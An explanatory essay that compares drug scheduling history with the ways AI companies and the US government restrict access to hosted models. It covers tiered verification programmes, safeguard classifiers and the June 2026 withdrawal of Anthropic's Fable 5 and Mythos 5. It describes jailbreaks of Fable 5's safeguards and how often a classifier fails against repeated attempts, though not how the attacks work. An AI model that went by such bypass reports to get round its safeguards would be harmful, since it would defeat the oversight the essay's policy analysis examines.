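In 1973 the government moved methaqualone and the three barbiturates into Schedule II within six weeks of each other. Hospital reports did not rise for any of the four as they fell for the others, which Gropper saw as an advantage of controlling similar drugs together. Reports of drugs outside the group also fell slightly, so the hospital data show no sign that large numbers of users switched to them. The data would not show a switch to a drug that sent fewer people to hospital, such as Valium.

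Methamphetamine use declined after Schedule II restricted the legal supply, but illegal manufacturers later replaced the lost supply, according to *Vision health perspectives on Breaking Bad*, a medical review of the drug's effects on the eyes. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* dates the drug's return to the late 1980s, in Hawaii and the western states. It spread through the Northwest and Southwest in the 1990s and was well established in the Midwest by 2000.

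The 1971 reclassification is unlikely to be the main cause of this later methamphetamine use. More than fifteen years separate the two, and few of the people who started using methamphetamine around 1990 could have been diet-pill patients in 1970. But the restriction did remove legal competition, which left the market to illegal producers.

Lawmakers then restricted the ingredients, as Japan had done in 1955. From 2004, many states limited over-the-counter sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, and Congress did the same nationally in 2006. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that methamphetamine use and the number of illegal laboratories fell for a few years. But the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year nearly tripled between 2010 and 2018. About two million people used it in 2019.

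### When substitution was a gain

Substitution reduces deaths if the new drug is safer and people don't take so much more of it that the advantage disappears. The switch from barbiturates to benzodiazepines is the clearest case. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Barbiturates drug profile* reports that Britain had 146.2 fatal overdoses per million barbiturate prescriptions between 1983 and 1999, compared with 7.4 per million benzodiazepine prescriptions. At those rates, deaths would have returned to the old level only if doctors had written about twenty benzodiazepine prescriptions for each barbiturate prescription they replaced.

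Barbiturates were so deadly partly because tolerance raises the dose a regular user needs more than it raises the lethal dose. Some users took 1.5 to 2.5 grams a day to stay intoxicated, which is close to the lethal dose of 2 to 3 grams for amobarbital or pentobarbital.

The British comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the drugs. Few British patients still took barbiturates by the 1980s, and they may have been older, sicker or more dependent than people on benzodiazepines. A rough check with American figures also suggests this. At the British rate for barbiturates, the 55 million sedative prescriptions that American doctors wrote each year at the peak would have led to about 8,000 deaths a year, whereas Fort's figure was 3,000 or more. Even 3,000 deaths would be about 55 per million prescriptions, which is still seven times the British rate for benzodiazepines.

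American tranquilizer prescriptions peaked at 100 million a year, about double the peak for sedatives. That difference is far too small to cancel out even a sevenfold safety advantage, so the switch almost certainly saved lives. Reclassification was only part of the reason, since British doctors moved to benzodiazepines years before Parliament controlled barbiturates.

The effect on addiction is much less clear. In 1978 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that nobody could count the people taking tranquilizers for too long, so there was no way to tell whether fewer Americans were dependent on sedatives than before. People who switched from legal stimulant pills to illegal methamphetamine were probably worse off, because they no longer had a doctor or a known dose.

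### The return of prescribed stimulants

Amphetamine came back as a medicine while still in Schedule II. In the 1990s, doctors began prescribing stimulants on a large scale for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at first mostly to children and later to many adults as well.

In 2008 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen compared the new figures with estimates for about 1969, when the first epidemic peaked. The number of Americans who used stimulants without medical reason, or were dependent on them, was nearly as high as in 1969, and consumption of prescribed amphetamines had returned to its old level. But the population had grown by about half, so a smaller share of Americans was affected. Rasmussen thought that anyone trying to reduce amphetamine abuse would have to consider stricter limits on the medicines.

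Prescribing kept growing. Americans used 7.9 metric tons of amphetamine in 2006 and 20 tons in 2016, according to *Trends in use of prescription stimulants in the United States and Territories*. They also used 9.6 tons of lisdexamfetamine, a drug approved in 2007 that the body converts into amphetamine. *Selecting the appropriate hurdles and endpoints for pentilludin, a novel antiaddiction pharmacotherapeutic* reports more than 30 million prescriptions a year for amphetamine-type drugs. The peak for all stimulants in the first epidemic was about 25 million. The same paper reports that 1.8 percent of Americans had misused a prescribed stimulant.

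The production quota did not prevent this growth, because it is based on estimated medical need, which rises when doctors diagnose more patients. In *Amphetamines*, an opinion article that calls the current situation an epidemic, Miller (2025) puts the 2021 quota at 25.3 tons. That figure may instead be the amount distributed. Miller says the FDA set the quota, although the DEA sets quotas, and cites reports of how much of the drug reached pharmacies and other retail buyers. If so, the figure still shows that use had more than tripled since 2006.

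More prescriptions do not necessarily mean more harm, since many people with ADHD went untreated in earlier decades. Miller's evidence of harm is mixed. Hospital stays related to amphetamines rose from 27 to 69 per 100,000 people between 2003 and 2014, but these figures probably include stays related to illegal methamphetamine. A better study, of 221,846 young patients with ADHD, found that new cases of psychosis were rare but about twice as common with amphetamine (0.21 percent) as with methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin (0.10 percent). Long-term evidence is still limited, and one review that Miller cites found no randomised trials of amphetamine for ADHD that lasted at least 24 weeks.

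By 2023 patients in the United States faced shortages of ADHD medicines. Jeffrey Lieberman, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, thought overdiagnosis was the bigger problem, because Americans took several times as much of these drugs as western Europeans. Miller does not show whether the quota contributed to the shortages. If most of the diagnoses were sound, patients needed a larger supply, but if Lieberman was right, the supply was already too large. Officials cannot tell which was true from sales figures, because these don't distinguish mistaken prescriptions from necessary ones.

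## How can access to an AI model be narrowed after release?

A company that hosts an AI model has more ways to restrict it than a government has to restrict a pill, because the company can look at each request. It can answer one question and refuse the next, or treat the same question differently depending on who asks. American officials can find out how many tons of amphetamine reach pharmacies, but not what each tablet is for.

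### Where the idea came from

Researchers who worried about the misuse of AI used to debate mainly which models and code to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that secrecy was too imprecise a way to prevent misuse. For example, Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive answers, so they published the model without the code that turned its output into text. This made the chatbot unusable except to people who found substitute code online, who could then use it without restriction. Shevlane concluded that no partial release would have allowed only the good uses.

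The alternative was to keep the model on the developer's computers and let people use it remotely, which Shevlane called structured access. The developer sets use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. It must also stop people from copying or altering the model, since anyone with their own copy could remove the use controls. OpenAI already provided access this way to its language model GPT-3. It treated some uses as safe (such as picking out the keywords in a passage), banned others (such as spam), and judged sensitive ones case by case. A developer who hosts a model can also withdraw a capability that later proves harmful.

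In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described how a company might narrow access to a model after release. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, and they expected some models to become dangerous later as users found ways to get more out of them, for example by connecting them to other software. Methamphetamine similarly did more damage in Japan once users began injecting it.

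In one of their invented cases, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests, and users find they can now run the model continuously as an automatic agent. Someone uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other safeguards.

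O'Brien and colleagues adapted this approach from how security teams respond to computer break-ins. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), describes the measures as a spectrum from limits on particular users to shutdown, and says a company can combine them.

### From a warning to withdrawal

A warning is the mildest measure. According to OpenAI, when its system flags a chat with GPT-5.5 as a possible cybersecurity risk, the user sees a notice that suggests rephrasing the request and links to a programme for security professionals. The notice appears immediately and may deter someone who is merely curious, but a determined attacker will rephrase the request. For an honest user, the notice is a small nuisance, though it is stronger than a warning on a drug label because it replaces the answer.

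Usage limits cap how many requests a user can make in an hour, or how many people can use a model at all. They take effect quickly because the company only has to change a setting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest them for harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. They do little to prevent a harm that requires only one good answer. People who use the model heavily for ordinary work run into the limits first.

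An account ban also works quickly once the company has identified an abuser, and it doesn't affect other users unless the company bans someone by mistake. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its models, that is, to find wording that makes a model ignore its safety training. But a banned person may open another account, and people who reach the model through another firm's app are harder to identify.

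A safeguard classifier screens requests rather than people, so it can stop a dangerous question from someone with no record of misuse. Its main drawback is false alarms, because nearly all questions are harmless. If users ask a million biology questions, ten of them dangerous, a classifier that catches 90 percent of the dangerous questions and flags 1 percent of the rest would stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

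*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that blocked almost every biology question when the Fable 5 model launched. Anthropic had judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 the company introduced a retrained classifier, which blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests in its tests. Most of the original blocks had therefore fallen on questions Anthropic later considered safe to answer, such as what a lab result meant. The figure does not show how many dangerous requests either classifier missed.

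The Fable case also shows that a company can put up a crude block almost immediately, but needs weeks to build one that doesn't affect most ordinary users.

Anthropic made the block less restrictive by rerouting the requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Users still get an answer, but attackers lose any extra help that only the stronger model could give. This works as long as the weaker model is itself safe enough. Professional biologists were affected most, because Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 after the August update.

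Retraining changes the model itself, so the restriction no longer depends on a separate filter. It is slower, because the company has to train and test a new version before replacing the old one. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that one common method, training on people's ratings of the model's answers, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying capability. A new jailbreak could make that capability accessible again. Cruder methods also weaken harmless uses. Shevlane notes that when OpenAI at first released only small versions of GPT-2 to limit misuse, those versions were worse at everything.

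Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return and for anyone to misuse a model anonymously. Each check takes minutes or days, and honest users give up some privacy. People without the right documents may lose access.

If the company then admits only people it has vetted, it shuts out everyone else at once, including many who would have used the model well. O'Brien and colleagues recommend drawing up a list of approved users in advance, so that hospitals or power companies, for example, do not lose access in an emergency while someone reviews their paperwork. They also imagine a case where another company's model leaks and people use it to get past the safeguards on the first company's model. The first company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but shuts the model down for everyone because it concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those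 customers' accounts.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops all use of it and can be done very quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone depended on either. When businesses have built a model into their own products, withdrawal breaks those products, which in some industries could lead to deaths. Suddenly stopping barbiturates is similarly dangerous for a dependent patient. To reduce the danger from withdrawing a model, O'Brien and colleagues propose that customers have a fallback system ready and that their contracts say the developer may restrict the model.

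A company can also withdraw a model gradually. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for security work. It has closed the model to new customers and plans to remove the preview version in February 2027, which gives existing customers time to move to a newer one. But when Anthropic had to withdraw two models over a security concern in June 2026, it took them offline for everyone.

### Who gets the strongest models

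By 2026 the two companies had turned these tools into standing programmes for cybersecurity and biology. In both fields the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. A company that tests its own network must know how to break in, and a laboratory that makes a live vaccine must grow the pathogen. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that AI should "meaningfully advantage" defenders, which means giving them capabilities that the public does not get.

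A draft Anthropic blog post that leaked in March 2026 described the company's Mythos model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic first restricted the model to a small group of selected organisations, and said that within weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In June it gave 150 more organisations access, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new organisations, which Anthropic declined to name, were in 15 countries and in industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

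Vetted defenders could also get looser safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised to extend this to Mythos-class models, and in October 2026 the company replaced the single level of access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also use multi-factor login and replace the keys that their software uses to reach the model at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
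- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and the writing of tools for them. Only organisations can apply. They need background checks on staff and evidence of real security work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small testing firm without such proof can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference, among other things. An organisation can have up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
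- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, sets no deadline and allows up to 25 users.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. Individuals over 18 can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse fewer security requests, and OpenAI checks their identity and whether they use hardware security keys. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which also gives access to models built for security work. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI is stricter with stronger models even when the user and the task stay the same. Blue access reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but a user needs Red access for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse less. The setting that reduces refusals is off until an administrator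 allows it and someone turns it on.

In biology, OpenAI offers approved organisations looser restrictions on its ordinary models and has a separate specialist model, GPT-Rosalind. For the ordinary models, organisations must prove who they are and show that the research fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They may use the models only for the purposes in their approved application, and must report any misuse within 24 hours. To get GPT-Rosalind, an institution must do research with a clear public benefit and name someone accountable for safety, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Academic laboratories have a separate route, but only at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic runs a similar scheme for its models, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

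These rules show whom the companies want to admit, but it is harder to tell whom they actually admit. The figure of about 200 organisations covers one model in June, before the three tiers existed, and neither company's programme page gives the number of applicants or refusals. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the checks mostly stop suspicious applicants or mostly inconvenience honest ones. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's ordinary safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

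### Are the tiers like drug schedules?

The access programmes look much like the schedules of the Controlled Substances Act. In both, as the danger rises, fewer people can get access, and they have to provide more evidence that they qualify.

| Drug class | Who can get the drug | Nearest AI tier | Who can get the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule, sold over the counter | Anyone | General release with standard safeguards | Anyone with an account |
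| Schedules III and IV | Patients with a prescription, refillable up to five times in six months | Defense Access, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations that do security work |
| Schedule II | Patients with a new prescription for each supply | Red Team Access, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations |
| Schedule I | Approved researchers | Specialized Access, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations that pass a further review |

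Some of the supporting rules are also similar. The 1965 drug law made companies keep records so that inspectors could find missing pills, and Anthropic normally keeps data on what approved users do to look for misuse. Both AI companies also guard against something like diversion. OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and Anthropic requires customers to get separate approval before using their access to serve clients.

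The bottom row is the weakest match. A drug is in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use, whereas Specialized Access exists because work such as testing power grids is necessary. Specialized Access also has no equivalent of a production quota. Anthropic limits how many people in an organisation can use the upper tiers, but each person can give a model many tasks, so 25 users could do far more than 25 people's work.

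The biggest difference is that each form of a drug has one schedule, while the same AI model can appear in every row of the table. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is on general release and in all three of Anthropic's tiers, and how much security work it will do varies by tier. The biology safeguards stay in place even for a customer with the highest cyber clearance. Amphetamine has a few medical uses and one main danger, so it made sense to classify the substance. With a general-purpose model, a regulator could attach the class to any of four things.

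Classifying the whole **model** is the easiest option to enforce, because the company only has to check who is logging in. It suits specialist models such as GPT-Rosalind. Applied to a general-purpose model, it would stop a translator from using the model because someone else could use it to attack a power grid.

Reclassifying a single capability leaves the rest of the model available. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 by blocking biology. But the restriction is only as good as the classifier that enforces it, and the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests is often unclear even to experts. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed from the toxic parts of snake venom. Early requests for help with that research might have looked like work on a poison.

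If the class depends on the **user**, a company can leave a capability open to the people who need it. OpenAI demonstrated this with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting the flaw for an ordinary user and offered a program to detect it instead. For a verified user, it built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it. But verification confirms who somebody is, and a verified person can still do harm. It can also divide users much as, in Herzberg's account, drug users were divided into respectable patients and street buyers. A bank's security team can easily produce the evidence Anthropic asks for, while a talented researcher who works alone cannot apply for Red Team Access at all.

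Classifying by **use** comes closest to what regulators care about, but use is the hardest to check. The same code can test a client's network or attack a stranger's, and an AI company sees the code but usually not who owns the target. Anthropic therefore requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, though it has to take their word for much of this.

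Drug law also combines these restrictions. The schedule covers the substance, and the prescription ties it to one patient and, at least in principle, one complaint. For a general-purpose model, the most workable combination is probably to put the capability in a restricted class and exempt approved users, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI have built. Putting the whole model in a restricted class then makes sense as a fallback, for when classifiers fail or a capability is too dangerous to rely on classifiers.

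### Who would write the prescription?

When a capability is restricted, someone has to decide who needs it. For drugs, that is a doctor, who examines the patient, knows something about the medicine and can lose a licence for prescribing it badly. No single party involved with an AI model has similar knowledge of both the user and the capability, along with similar accountability for granting access.

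At present the AI company decides who gets access. It knows the model better than anyone outside and can watch how people use it after approval, which a doctor can't do with pills. But it knows applicants mostly from documents, and it earns money from every customer it admits, as if a drug manufacturer were writing the prescriptions. Smith, Kline and French, which also profited from each new patient, described depression so broadly that a large share of any doctor's patients fit the description.

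An AI company has reason to be cautious, since a disaster traced to its model could ruin it, and the first Fable 5 classifier was if anything too strict. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. But it also weighs an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion is vague enough to favour large or well-connected customers. Customers and applicants also have little protection against a bad decision. OpenAI can suspend a biology customer without a refund, at its sole discretion, to protect its services "or its business". An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but the programme's rules mention no outside appeal.

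Once an organisation has approval, its own administrator usually chooses which staff get access. The employer knows what its people do and whether a test has permission. It also has an incentive to be careful, because OpenAI's biology terms generally make the customer pay if its breach of the rules leads to a claim by someone else. But the employer also wants the work done, and it risks losing the tool if it reports its own misuse within 24 hours, as the terms require. Employers also can't screen people who work alone, and they are not a safeguard when a firm's owners are the ones misusing the tool.

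The closest equivalent to a prescribing doctor would be an independent, licensed expert who signs for each user and loses the right to practise after signing carelessly. Such an expert would know the field and the applicant better than the AI company does. Anthropic accepts certificates such as OSCP as evidence of a security tester's skill, but they do not make the holder responsible for anyone else's access. The accountable person that OpenAI wants for GPT-Rosalind has some of that responsibility, but works for the applicant. Even with independent experts, a few who signed too readily could supply a large market, as doctors who over-prescribed amphetamine did. Applicants might also lie about their profession, which amphetamine patients had no reason to do.

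A public body deciding on access would have no product to sell, and it may have information about criminals and foreign governments that companies lack. But it would know less about the model than the developer does, its staff might fear blame for a wrong approval more than they valued a useful one, and it could favour its own country's organisations. Shevlane suggests a lighter role, in which governments set the standard and companies apply it, just as the law sets a drinking age and shops check it. Shevlane also proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use each capability. This would separate decisions about access from sales and spare small developers the cost of running their own checks.

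Drug law always relied on pharmacists and federal inspectors as well as doctors. Responsibility for Anthropic's top tier is partly divided in a similar way, because the US government takes part in the review. For the lower tiers and OpenAI's published programmes, an independent body could start by auditing a sample of approvals and refusals, as FDA inspectors once went through a pharmacy's prescriptions.

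## What happened when two AI models were withdrawn in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two AI models already in service, a decision AI companies had always made themselves. According to Fortune (2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and when a classifier flagged a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and networks.

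Officials already had reason to worry about this family of models. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts Anthropic's report that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, found flaws in every major operating system and browser. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to access the restricted model, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

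Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic warned at the time that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards almost immediately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the government, and his call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set off the official response. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate.

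On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

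Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply the model to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.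 Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos, but now it needed the government's approval for each user.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

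Fable 5 came back with a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocked the technique Amazon had reported. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, and users saw a notice when this happened. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming.

A classifier that blocks 99 percent of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also watches for repeated misuse. Anthropic added that the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99 percent figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how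 well the classifier would stop a new one.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that it had treated as a reason to restrict the model.

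Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria, which is unsurprising because Anthropic proposed the scale after losing two products over that technique.

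### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had run White House AI policy, gave the administration's account. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the Commerce Department then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem. He said a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

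Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, had no details of the problem and never refused to fix it.

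Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that a demonstration the company had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. Its fuller account on June 30 added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

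These tests are the most specific evidence either side published, and other researchers could check them if they had Amazon's report. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests covered only what Amazon had demonstrated, so they could not rule out that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. Fox Business reported, without giving technical details, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

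The government may also have had evidence it did not share. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the Fable 5 flaw. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

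Officials also described different goals. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic could fix the flaw itself but could do little about the government's security.

### No published standard

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18, when the models had been off for nearly a week and the government had published no criteria for their return. They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had used, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

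The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) suggested that even the administration did not know what a company would have to do to release a model as capable as Mythos. The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, argued that the improvised process was in some ways worse than that. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

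The lack of a standard also made a political motive hard to rule out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. Amazon's warning supports his denial because it came from outside the government, but a published test applied to every company would have been more convincing.

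Some critics of the order accepted its aim. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but called the order an arbitrary way to provide it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### A law made for another purpose

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

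Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered far more than that regulation's usual targets, applying to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

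It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The rule on "deemed exports" treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But when someone uses Fable 5, they send a question and get an answer, and the model stays on the computers that run it. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

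The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the government's case plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might count if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Commerce restricted the whole model rather than particular answers. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay found this unconvincing because the deemed-export rules exempt finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

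The order also fit the danger poorly because the law behind it let Commerce restrict only foreigners' access. Anthropic cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because it could not distinguish them from foreign users. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept the same flawed model open to every American, including criminals. Meanwhile, the order kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model just as the company needed to repair it.

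### The cost to customers

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor, but businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their work had no warning. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the controls, which they argued could help America's adversaries more than hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026). Organisations abroad that used Mythos 5 for defence waited longest, because the partial return on June 26 covered only US organisations. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

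### The case for acting first

On June 12 officials had a credible report of a flaw in a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and could not know how much an attacker could do with it. They could restore the model after a shutdown if the flaw proved minor, but they could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days, so attackers had had little time to find and exploit the flaw.

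A Commerce spokesman later stressed that the department had done its work "in just two weeks" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical of the process, but even it accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It recommends that Congress consider a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

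If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same things, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch to one of them, and the order protected almost nobody. Anthropic said on June 12 that it knew of no harm from any jailbreak of Fable 5, so the shutdown's effect can't be measured by a drop in attacks. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days while experts compared the models was easy to justify, but keeping Fable 5 off for more than two weeks is harder to defend unless the secret evidence was much stronger.

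### GPT-5.6 and the next release

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, after showing them to the government for about a month. At the government's request, it at first limited access to around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that each customer would need government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

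OpenAI complied but said this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the administration approved a wider launch in early July and that OpenAI scheduled it for July 9. The public therefore waited about two weeks longer than OpenAI had planned.

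The GPT-5.6 limits were a form of pre-release review, since the public had never had the models. The president's June 2 order had called such review voluntary, and OpenAI agreed to the limits, but it did so two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The limits also weaken the claim that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI never lost a product customers were already using.

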